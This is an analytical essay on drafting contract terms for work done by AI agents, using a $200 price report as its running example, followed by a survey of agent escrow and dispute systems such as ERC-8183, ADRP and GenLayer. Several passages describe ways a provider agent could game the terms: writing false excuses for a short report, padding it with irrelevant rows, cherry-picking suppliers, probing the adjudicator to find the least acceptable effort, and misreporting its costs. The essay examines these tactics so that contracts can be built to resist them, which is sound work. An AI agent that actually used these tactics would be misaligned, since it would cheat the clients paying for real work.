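A presumptive rule holds unless there is a good reason to depart from it. The clause for the price report could read:

> The report must contain 500 rows. A shorter report earns the full fee if the provider shows that the market offered fewer prices that week.

The row count settles the matter unless the provider produces evidence of a shortage, so the client has nothing to prove. An honest provider no longer has to pad the table, but a dishonest one can stop early and blame the market, and a language model can easily write a plausible excuse.

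Whether lying pays depends on the penalty for a rejected excuse. In the earlier example, stopping at 430 rows saved the provider $12. If a rejected excuse costs it the whole $200 fee, lying is worthwhile only if the adjudicator accepts more than 94% of false excuses. If the provider instead loses $0.40 for each of the 70 missing rows, a rejected excuse costs $28 and the threshold falls to 57%. A milder penalty costs less for providers who can't prove a real shortage, but it also makes false excuses more attractive. The parties can make lying harder by requiring the provider to report the shortage before the deadline and attach signed receipts for its searches.

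### A threshold that settles the matter

A safe harbour starts from a standard and adds a threshold that guarantees compliance:

> The provider must make a reasonable effort to give an accurate picture of the market. A provider with signed receipts for current prices from 20 of the 25 listed suppliers has made a reasonable effort.

A provider with 19 receipts loses its automatic protection, but the shortfall isn't itself a breach. The adjudicator then judges whether the provider's effort was reasonable. The provider must prove that it reached the threshold, which is easy if it has the receipts. Below the threshold, the client would normally have to prove that the effort was unreasonable, though the parties may prefer to put that burden on the provider because it holds the search logs.

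An agent would exploit this clause by choosing the 20 suppliers whose websites are easiest to read. The five it leaves out might include the one with a third of the market, and the client can't complain because, under the clause, checking those 20 already counts as reasonable. A safe harbour of 500 rows would be worse still, since it would fully protect the list of screws. The threshold therefore has to be hard to reach without doing most of the work an honest provider would do. The parties could also have a program draw the 20 names at random after signing, so that the provider can't choose which five to ignore.

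### A clause against abuse

The presumptive rule protects the provider when the row count is too strict. An anti-abuse clause protects the client when the count is too lenient, and a contract can contain both:

> A report that meets these conditions earns no fee if no reasonable client would regard its rows as a survey of the market.

Many tax laws have a similar clause against transactions whose only purpose is to avoid tax. Here the client has to prove the abuse, and the provider is paid if the client can't.

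The parties could write "in good faith" instead, but the adjudicator would then have to judge the provider's motives. That would require records of the agent's reasoning, which may be missing or misleading, and the adjudicator might treat two identical tables differently. Under the wording above, the adjudicator considers only what the table is good for. The disadvantage is that a provider that honestly misunderstood the job also loses its fee.

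Both sides can exploit the clause. A provider can mix 150 rows of screws with 350 genuine rows, so that the table looks thin but not absurd. A client that no longer needs the report can call it abusive to save $200. A stricter standard of proof protects the provider from false accusations, but it also makes the 150 rows of screws more likely to pass. The client's accusations will be easier to test if the contract states what the report is for, such as choosing a supplier for next month's orders.

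### Factors and examples

The parties can also keep the standard and list what the adjudicator should consider:

> When judging whether the effort was reasonable, the adjudicator considers the share of the market covered, the age of the prices, the attempts to reach each supplier, and whether the provider disclosed any gaps.

A list like this leaves the weights open, which was Diver's complaint. But as Korobkin (2000) explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, it is more rule-like than a bare test of reasonableness because it names the relevant facts. His example is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the court named six characteristics relevant to deciding when public policy forbids a contract clause that excuses a service provider from its own negligence. If a contract has none of the six, a later court can decide the case without returning to the general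 principle, but in most cases the list alone doesn't give the answer.

For the price report, the client would have to show that the effort fell short, and the provider would supply the records on each factor. A provider that wants to look diligent will do well on whatever is easy. It might try a dead website thirty times but skip a large supplier whose prices require a phone call. Giving each factor a weight and setting a pass mark would settle which factor matters most, but it would also turn the list into a rule, and the provider would then go after the easiest points.

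Agreed examples have a similar weakness. If the contract gives two attempts on the same day as an example of insufficient effort, a provider could try at 23:59 and again at 00:01. An adjudicator who treats the example as an illustration will reject this, while one who treats it as a rule will accept it. The contract should therefore specify whether its examples are binding or only guidance.

### Asking before acting

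When a large supplier's website is down on Thursday, the provider could simply ask the adjudicator what to do. An advance ruling is an answer that the adjudicator gives before a party acts and has to respect afterwards. A clause for it could read:

> Either party may describe a situation to the adjudicator and ask what the term requires. The answer binds both parties for this report if the description was true and complete.

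The provider reports two failed attempts and the supplier's market share, and the adjudicator tells it to telephone. If the client later complains, the provider only has to prove that it made the call. To set the ruling aside, the client has to show that the provider left out something important.

Such rulings can be worth much more than they cost. In the earlier example, a provider had to guess how much effort a term required. Reducing the spread of its uncertainty from 5 to 1 lowered its expected cost by 5.7 units, or $57. A question costs $2, so asking would be worthwhile even if the answer brought only a modest part of that reduction.

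A provider can also use the questions to find the least work that would be acceptable. If it wants to know how many of 25 suppliers it must cover, five yes-or-no questions can find the smallest acceptable number for a total of $10. The provider then has a precise threshold that the client never agreed to, and loses the uncertainty that encouraged it to do broader work. The provider can also leave out awkward facts, or rephrase a question until it gets an answer it likes. To limit this, the adjudicator could answer only questions about situations that have already arisen, and show each question to the client before ruling.

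Binding answers matter because a person who relies on a prediction isn't protected if it turns out to be wrong. Montana replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and the state's supreme court struck the law down for giving drivers too little notice of which speeds were legal. The Law & Liberty essay suggests that an app could solve this by predicting the reasonable speed from the road, the weather and the time of day. But a driver who followed the app could still lose in court if the court disagreed with its prediction.

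### Contracts that issue instructions

The contracts described in *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) go further than advance rulings. The parties set a broad objective, and software turns it into specific instructions at the time of performance, using information gathered after they signed. A party breaches the contract by disobeying an instruction. Unlike smart contracts, self-driving contracts still rely on courts for enforcement.

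Casey and Niblett's main example is a merger in which each company must help the deal close. The companies could instruct the software to close the deal if closing increases their joint gain, instead of listing the required actions or promising "reasonable efforts". The software would then determine which actions were worth their cost. Either company could check in advance what the software would require in any hypothetical situation. Casey and Niblett compare this to answers in sealed envelopes, each marked with the situation in which to open it.

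At the time of the prediction, the closest real examples were prices that adjusted automatically, such as car insurance premiums based on data from a device in the car. A language model can now turn "reasonable effort" into an instruction to phone a supplier, so the technical part of the prediction looks much more plausible. Two of the prediction's assumptions are harder to satisfy.

The first assumption is that the answers are fixed from the start. Casey and Niblett concede that software that learns may treat similar cases differently over time, but argue that its answers are still predetermined if one counts what it has learned. Even so, the answer a provider gets in March may no longer hold when it acts in May. The parties would have to fix the version of the model, or record its answer and treat that as binding. The other assumption is that the software can find out what each action costs.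 If a phone call costs the provider $5 and it reports $50, the software may not require the call. Casey and Niblett expect monitoring to improve, but it will more easily reveal whether the provider made the call than what the call would have cost.

Sheppard's work on automating the reasonable person raises another doubt, about how software will interpret a standard. He argues that automation depends on how fast technology improves and what benefits people see in it, and also on how far they will bend the law to accept a lower standard of performance. In his extreme example, a society willing to settle disputes by spinning a wheel of fortune could automate its courts almost immediately.

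A marketplace could make a similar but less obvious compromise by interpreting "reasonable effort" as average conduct. If one company ran most of the providers and they all tried a dead website only once, trying once would count as reasonable. Sheppard expects better technology to make more demanding interpretations practical eventually. But he also notes that replacing jurors with a machine removes a way for citizens to take part in government, which better technology can't restore. That loss matters for public courts, but much less for a dispute over a $200 report that would never have reached a jury.

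### Three designs for a thousand jobs

An example shows how much it matters when a judge is used. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000 price reports at $200 each. All of them pass the automatic checks, but 50 are evasive and worthless to their clients. A judge costs $2 per report and is wrong 10% of the time, whether the report is evasive or honest. The marketplace can rely on checks alone, have the judge review every report, or have it review only the reports that clients challenge. In the third design, clients challenge 80 reports, including all 50 evasive ones.

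| Design | Cost of judging | Evasive reports paid | Honest reports refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | $0 | 50 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Judge every job | $2,000 | 5 | 95 | $22,000 |
| Judge 80 challenged jobs | $160 | 5 | 3 | $1,760 |
| Judge challenged jobs, but clients spot only half the evasion | $110 | 27.5 | 3 | $6,210 |

The total is the cost of judging plus $200 for each mistake. Both kinds of mistake mostly move money from one party to the other, so the total measures the wronged parties' losses more than the loss to society.

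Judging every job gives a worse result than judging none. The judge catches 45 evasive reports, but it also refuses 95 honest ones because honest reports are much more common, so two-thirds of its refusals are wrong. With this judge, reviewing everything beats using checks alone only if more than 110 of the 1,000 reports are evasive. With 50 evasive reports, it does so only if the judge's error rate is below 4%.

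Clients' challenges help because more than half of the challenged reports are evasive, compared with one in twenty overall. As a result, the same judge is right in 45 of its 48 refusals.

If clients spot only 25 of the 50 evasive reports, the judge never sees the other 25, and it wrongly approves two or three of those it sees. The loss rises to $6,210, still less than under the other two designs. Having the same judge also review 100 of the unchallenged reports at random would not fix this, because it would catch two or three more evasive reports but refuse about ten honest ones. Reviewing every job would become the best design only if the judge erred less than about 1.6% of the time.

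The comparison also assumes that the number of evasive reports stays at 50. When clients spot all the evasion, a provider that lists screws gets paid one time in ten and earns $17 on average, while an honest search earns about $109. When they spot half, listing screws earns $107, almost as much as an honest search. If they spotted 45%, listing screws would earn $116, and a provider that cared only about profit would switch to it.

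Providers might not know how much their clients miss, and the form of the term affects how quickly they find out. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) analyses states that sometimes lack the capacity to enforce their laws. When a state doesn't enforce a rule, people get a fairly clear signal that they can break it to some extent without punishment. When it doesn't enforce a standard, the signal is noisier, so people may go on complying even though the state couldn't punish them. Similarly, a provider that gets paid for 500 rows of screws can be fairly sure that nobody checked them, but a provider whose thin report goes unchallenged under an anti-abuse clause can't tell whether the client found it adequate or never read it.

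The third design also needs a deposit or filing fee to discourage groundless challenges. Without one, a client with an honest report gains $18 on average by complaining, even after paying the judge's $2. If every client complained, the judge would again review every job and refuse 95 honest reports.

### Whether an override destroys the rule

A provider might object that it accepted the row count because it wanted to know in advance whether it would be paid. If an adjudicator can later refuse a table that meets every condition, the contract may only appear to contain a rule.

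One answer comes from Kaplow's account of rules, which depends on what people can know before they act. Most people can still know what to do under a presumptive rule if adjudicators set it aside only in unusual cases, and adjudicators need to apply the standard only in those cases. In the third design, 3 of the 950 honest reports lose their fee, which costs an honest provider about $0.63 per report on average. If the judge reviewed every job, the cost would be $20. The override is equally available in both designs, and the provider's certainty depends on how often somebody uses it.

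A rule gradually becomes a standard if exceptions to it are common and hard to predict. Korobkin describes a speed limit of 65 miles per hour that courts occasionally waive for drivers who sped up to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital. That law is still recognisably a rule. If judges often excused speeding for reasons nobody could foresee, it would gradually become a standard, even if the posted limit stayed the same. Foreseeable exceptions do much less to turn a rule into a standard. A rule that gives custody of children to the mother unless she is addicted to drugs is more complex than one without the exception, but a lawyer can still predict how it will apply in most cases.

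For the price report, this favours an override with narrow, stated grounds over a general appeal to fairness. Some honest providers will still be unsure whether the override could be used against them. For example, if one supplier sells most of the goods in a market, an accurate table might take 300 of its 500 rows from that supplier, and a client could mistake this for evasion. A provider in this position can pay $2 for an advance ruling before it delivers, which restores most of the certainty that the override removed.

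## Escrow, evaluators and dispute panels for AI agents

Overrides, challenges and advance rulings all need an adjudicator whose decision controls the payment. The draft Ethereum specification ERC-8183 has about the simplest arrangement: one evaluator decides whether the escrow pays out. Other designs add panels, fees and appeals, but most are still drafts or announcements.

### One evaluator and no appeal

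Under ERC-8183, only the evaluator can approve the provider's work, and nobody can replace the evaluator once the client has created the job. The evaluator can be the client, a third party such as an AI judge, or a program on the blockchain. Crapis and colleagues give the example of a program that verifies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A much simpler program could pay for any table with 500 rows.

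The specification includes no appeal or arbitration. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes, and a rejection is final. The evaluator can even reject a job before the provider has delivered anything. If the job expires undecided, the client gets a refund, even if the provider delivered a good report weeks earlier. A client that acts as its own evaluator can therefore avoid paying for good work by letting the job expire.

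The client can also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. A hook might turn away providers with bad records. But if a hook blocks approval until the job expires, the client gets a refund, because hooks can't block refunds. The published example code limits this risk by accepting only hooks the operator has approved. Before starting work, a provider should still check who the evaluator is, what the hook does and when the job expires.

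The same code can pay the evaluator a share of the budget, but only if it approves the work. With a 1% share, an evaluator earns $2 for approving a 500-row table of screws and nothing for rejecting it after a careful read. Clients can stop hiring an evaluator that approves everything, but only if they notice the bad reports.

For valuable jobs, Crapis and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a reputation or a deposit to lose. For reputation, they point to ERC-8004, a separate specification for agents' identities and track records. A completed job would count in the provider's favour, and a rejected one could count against it, depending on the reason and on who rejected it. Later clients and providers may learn from these records whom to avoid, but the records don't repay a provider whose work was wrongly rejected. A biased evaluator could also damage an honest provider's record.

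Developers who publicly discussed the draft by Crapis and colleagues found the evaluator harder to build than the escrow. One operator had been running a similar system off the blockchain since December 2025, with an AI model as the evaluator, and reported that making the evaluator reliable for research and creative work took "significant iteration". Another developer objected that a rejection ends the job, so a provider can't fix a small fault and resubmit.

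ThoughtProof, which builds verification software, tested a panel of three models from different companies. They were unanimous in 49 of 50 clear cases but disagreed in 10 of 50 borderline ones. ThoughtProof wrote the borderline cases itself, and at least one disagreement came from a model's factual error, so the test is weak evidence of how often such panels disagree in practice.

Another commenter argued that payment should be the default, because disputes should be rare in a healthy economy. That fits the earlier comparison of 1,000 price reports, in which judging every report lost far more than judging only the challenged ones. Two agents can adopt this default without changing the specification by making the evaluator a program that runs the automatic checks, waits three days, and approves the report unless the client objects. If the client objects, the program sends the dispute to a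 panel and carries out the panel's verdict. The job has to expire after the last possible appeal, or the client could take a refund while the panel was still deciding.

### Proof that an agent acted

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure for such disputes, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. Its premise is that proof of what an agent did doesn't prove that the agent satisfied the deal. A signed log can show that the provider opened 20 websites and uploaded a file, but not that the file is what the client ordered.

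The document is a proposal from one vendor, SwarmSync.AI, which employs Stone and would choose the arbitrators. The draft appears on the website of the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical specifications, but anyone can submit a draft there, and the IETF has not adopted this one. Stone submitted the current version as an individual on 4 September 2026, and it expires on 8 March 2027.

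ADRP divides disputes into two classes. Code settles the "cryptographic" class, which covers altered logs, impossible timestamps, expired authority, outside data that contradicts the log, and actions beyond what the agent's owner permitted. Arbitrators settle the "semantic" class, which covers poor quality, unclear criteria, missed deadlines, and work that complies with the wording but is unfit for its purpose, such as a list of 500 screws. A program can still settle a dispute over a missed deadline if the contract states the deadline in machine-readable form.

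Whoever files a complaint states which class it belongs to, and the software has to check that the evidence fits that class. Otherwise, a client that dislikes a report could allege a broken log to try to get a quick automatic refund. Stone expects adversaries to probe the boundary between classes.

To reduce the number of semantic disputes, ADRP requires each order to include acceptance criteria that a machine can read. There are four kinds:

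- a text pattern, which could require every link to begin with a listed supplier's address
- a data format, which could require a price and a date in every row
- a fixed function, which could count the rows
- a flag that leaves the question to an arbitrator, which would suit "an accurate picture of the market"

A dispute goes to arbitration if the order has no criteria or contains the flag. If every check passes, the dispute resolves automatically. The draft doesn't make clear whether a client could still complain that the report was unfit for its purpose. Under one passage, all such complaints go to arbitrators, but under the automatic result, the screws would be accepted.

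ADRP also reverses the default in ERC-8183. In the draft's sample criteria, the provider gets paid if the client stays silent for 72 hours after delivery.

### From a complaint to a final ruling

Under ADRP, an agent can flag a problem, but only the person or company it works for, or a delegate such as a compliance team, can file a complaint. On small deals, a flag expires after 72 hours if nobody acts on it. The filing rule keeps an agent from starting a costly dispute by itself, but a dispute can then wait for a person to file it even when AI models will judge it.

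Ordinary disputes of up to $1,000 go to a panel of five AI models, which has four hours to decide and needs three votes. Larger ones go to human arbitrators, who have 24 hours. A verifiable random draw picks the panel from SwarmSync's list, so neither party can choose its judges, but both depend on SwarmSync to compile a fair list. The loser can appeal an AI panel's ruling within 12 hours and a human panel's within 48. An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to five new arbitrators, four of whom must agree. Their ruling is final.

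Stone illustrates the procedure with a $250 hotel booking. A small business asks its agent for a room in "Portland", and the agent books one in Maine instead of Oregon. The log is accurate, so checking it doesn't settle the dispute. The order contained no acceptance criteria, although a check for the state would have been easy to write if someone had anticipated the ambiguity. The panel finds that the agent's choice was reasonable but that the business meant Oregon, and it returns $175 to the business and gives $75 to the seller. The business also gets back half of its $25 filing fee.

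Later panels must look up earlier rulings on similar orders and either follow them or explain why they don't apply. The first version of ADRP stores rulings under the hash of the order's template, and Stone leaves searching by meaning to a later version. Since changing one word changes the hash, rulings will at first be easy to find only for templates that many agents reuse unaltered, which are also the templates for which precedent is most useful.

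The draft contradicts itself on what happens when arbitrators miss their deadline. Its table of settings gives the buyer a refund, while the text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel. The text has the better rule, because an automatic refund would let a buyer with a weak case win by flooding the arbitrators with messages until time ran out. Stone warns against this, so the table may be left over from an earlier version.

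To argue that ADRP is needed, Stone claims that about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain-based court with human jurors, depend on ambiguous specifications. Stone cites only Kleros's home page for this figure, so it is best treated as Stone's own. ADRP has no results yet. Stone calls for a 90-day trial before launch and warns against promising that more than 90% of disputes will resolve automatically, because that depends on how well people write their acceptance criteria. Two of the agents in the brainstorming session behind the design estimated the chance that a typical order would have adequate criteria, one at 25% and the other at 35–45%. These are guesses, but they suggest that many disputes would need arbitrators.

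### When a complaint pays

ADRP charges a filing fee of 10% of the deal's value, with a minimum of $1 for small deals. Suppose that a client gets the fee back if it wins and loses all of it otherwise. If V is the value of the job, F the fee and q the client's chance of winning a full refund, filing pays when

qV > (1 − q)F, or q > F / (V + F)

On a $50 job the fee is $5, so filing makes money on average if the chance of winning exceeds 5/55, or about 9%. On a $5 job the $1 minimum fee raises the threshold to 1/6, or about 17%.

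A client loses the whole fee only if the panel finds the complaint frivolous, and loses half if the client brought new evidence. The losing side also pays the arbitrators 2% of the deal's value, with a minimum of $0.50. Fees are capped at $1,000.

| Value of job | Filing fee | Threshold from the fee alone | Threshold with arbitrators' pay, frivolous complaint | Threshold with arbitrators' pay, new evidence |
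|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | 17% | 23% | 17% |
| $50 | $5 | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| $200 | $20 | 9% | 11% | 7% |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 1% | 3% | 2% |

These fees deter only hopeless complaints. If a panel is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example of filing fees, a client with a good $200 report still gains about $43 on average by complaining, even if it forfeits the whole fee when it loses. The fee would deter that client only if the panel ruled against good reports less than 11% of the time. On a $5 job, the fee deters more complaints, including those from clients with real grievances but little evidence.

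The fees could also give arbitrators a reason to find complaints frivolous, because Stone allows forfeited fees to fund the arbitrator pool. On a $50 job, the arbitrators' 2% comes to $1 whoever loses, but finding the complaint frivolous could bring the pool another $5, to the benefit of any arbitrators who share in it.

### How a GenLayer panel decides

GenLayer is a blockchain network whose validators, the computers that confirm transactions, run a variety of AI models. Its contracts can include questions that need judgment, such as whether a report describes the market accurately. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, five randomly chosen validators handle each transaction by default, but a project can change the number.

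One validator acts as leader, runs the contract and proposes a result. The others run it themselves and submit encrypted votes, to keep them from copying one another. If a majority agrees with the proposal, the network accepts it and an appeal period begins. If nobody appeals, the result becomes permanent. Without a majority, the network may appoint a new leader or leave the result undetermined.

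Models rarely word their answers identically, so the contract's developer also decides what counts as agreement. The developer can require identical outputs, have a model compare the outputs against written criteria, or write a special test. Requiring identical outputs makes sense for a row count, but comparing answers about "reasonable effort" may itself need judgment.

Anyone who disagrees with a result can appeal by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first decide whether the result should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes a result, and the old and new validators review it together. The number of validators roughly doubles with each further round, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Anyone can pay the processing costs, but an appeal that nobody funds may not go ahead.

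Published figures for the maximum size of these panels differ. The *GenLayer Fee Distribution Simulator* uses ordinary rounds of 5, 11, 23 and 47 validators and appeal rounds of 7, 13, 25 and 49, and both series rise to a maximum of 1,000. Unchained's summary of an interview with the head of GenLayer Labs, *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*, gives a maximum of 1,500. The simulator's settings may not match the network's, and GenLayer's explanation of appeals gives no limit other than the total number of validators.

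The largest panels cost too much for small deals. If each validator's opinion cost $0.40, the first panel of five would cost $2, but a panel of 1,000 would cost $400, twice the price of the report.

Larger panels protect well against a corrupt minority. If one owner secretly controls a fifth of all validators, that owner will hold a majority on about 6% of random panels of five, 1% of panels of 11, and fewer than 0.1% of panels of 23. But GenLayer relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that judges err independently and are each right more than half the time. In the earlier example of hard disputes, where each model was right only 35% of the time, a majority's accuracy falls from 24% with five models to 15% with 11 and 7% with 23. An appeal to a larger panel can therefore make it more likely that a shared misreading is upheld.

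### Paying judges to agree

Nobody has a separate record of the right answer, so a network has to define correct validation by something it can observe. In its *Economic Model*, GenLayer offers validators rewards for "correctly validating transactions". In *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution*, which documents the simulator, validators who vote with the majority earn a fee and those in the minority pay a penalty.

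In an easy dispute, this encourages honesty. A validator that sees 500 rows of screws expects the others to see them too, so an honest vote is the most likely to earn the fee. The incentive changes when a validator notices something it expects the others to miss. Suppose it finds that all the prices in a plausible report were copied from last month, but estimates a 75% chance that the majority will approve it. If the fee and the penalty are both $0.40, then on average a vote to approve earns $0.20 and an honest vote to reject loses $0.20.

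Careful validators can lose money in the same way. Suppose that quick and careful readings lead to different verdicts in one dispute in ten. If the other validators all read quickly, a careful one is in the minority in those disputes and earns on average $0.08 less per case, in addition to bearing the cost of the extra reading. If the others all read carefully, a careful validator earns $0.08 more per case than a quick one, which is worthwhile only if the extra reading costs less than that. Either habit can therefore persist once all the validators share it, but quick reading is easier to fall into. A provider that expects quick reading can write a report that looks good at a glance.

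Appeals partly counteract this. In the simulator, a successful appellant gets back one and a half times its bond, an unsuccessful one forfeits it, and the overturned majority pays a penalty. Someone with no other interest in the dispute gains from appealing only if the chance of success exceeds two-thirds, while a provider with $200 at stake and a $100 bond needs a chance of about 29%. But the validators who hear the appeal also have to predict a majority, so the appeal helps only if they are likely to notice what the first panel missed.

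Rewarding agreement among validators helps the parties by making verdicts easier to predict. If every validator looks for the most obvious reading of "reasonable effort", the provider can look for it too. But that reading may be a poor one, and it does little to help parties who wanted an unusual term.

GenLayer requires validators to deposit at least 42,000 of its own tokens to take part. They can also lose some of that deposit for conduct such as missing the deadline for a task or an appeal. These penalties are easier to justify because a program can check whether a validator missed a deadline.

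### The Internet Court

In July 2026, a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched the Internet Court. It is mainly an open standard that connects existing protocols for finding an agent, negotiating, holding money in escrow and resolving disputes. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), the standard includes ERC-8183 among its contract protocols and sends disputes to GenLayer, Kleros or UMA. The article includes a disclosure that it covers a client of a company connected to the publisher, and it does not include the number of disputes decided.

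Internet Court's (2026) instructions for agents from March describe an earlier version that used contracts on a test network for the Base blockchain, with GenLayer's validators as an AI jury if the parties disagreed. A directory showed four installations of the instructions, though agents could also have obtained them elsewhere. The summary of the GenLayer interview describes GenLayer's network as not yet live.

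The three dispute services differ in more than speed, so the choice of service could change the result. Before the work starts, two agents that adopt the standard should agree on which service to use and what question to put to it.

### Jurors, token holders and arbitrators

Kleros has used human jurors since 2018. Jurors deposit tokens, and Kleros picks a panel from them at random, with larger deposits giving a better chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority win money from those who don't, so they have the same reason as GenLayer's validators to predict one another's votes. Appeals go to a larger panel. People may notice things that models miss, but they take longer and cost more.

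UMA treats a claim as true unless somebody disputes it. The provider could assert that it had delivered an accurate report and post a bond. If nobody disputed the assertion within a set period, it would stand. If somebody posted a bond against it, holders of UMA's token would vote, and the losing side would forfeit its bond. This method requires little judging when disputes are rare, but holders with more tokens have more votes.

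In March 2025, a market on Polymarket, a betting site that uses UMA, paid out "yes" on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States, although no agreement had been made. A large holder of UMA tokens had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket accepted that the result went against its own guidance but refused refunds.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The system drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. The association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announces a separate panel for disputes about smart contracts and digital assets. Both services suit larger disputes better than a dispute over a $200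 report, where a human arbitrator's fee would probably exceed the amount at stake.

| System | Who picks the adjudicator | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | The client, when creating the job | In the example code, the provider's payment is reduced by a fee on approval | Nobody within the system |
| ADRP | A random draw from SwarmSync's list | The filer pays a fee, and the loser pays the arbitrators | One appeal panel |
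| GenLayer | A random draw from the validators | The user, plus the appellant's bond | Larger panels |
| Kleros | A random draw weighted by deposits | The parties | Larger panels |
| UMA | Token holders choose to vote | The side that loses its bond | Nobody after the vote |
| American Arbitration Association | The parties, or the association if they can't agree | The parties | A court, on narrow grounds |

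Several other services are at an earlier stage. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, plans to have AI and human arbitrators review disputed work by agents, but EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* notes that its chief executive did not present this as available. On 4 December, Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform where businesses, customers and agents can settle disputes by agreement and mediation. W3C's *Call for Participation in Agentic Arbitration Protocol Community Group* invites people to develop common formats that would let agents file and defend claims without human help. These announcements show that companies expect disputes between agents, but not that any of the services resolves them well.

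### When a court disagrees

A company that loses before an AI panel may still go to an ordinary court. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. If other courts take the same view, a winner may struggle to enforce a decision that AI models made on their own. Stone concedes that ADRP can't guarantee enforcement, and limits its first version to deals between American businesses.

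Escrow makes this less important for small deals. Once a program has paid the winner, the winner doesn't need a court's help, and the loser would have to sue to challenge the result. Few companies would do that over a $200 price report, so the evaluator or the last panel usually has the final say.
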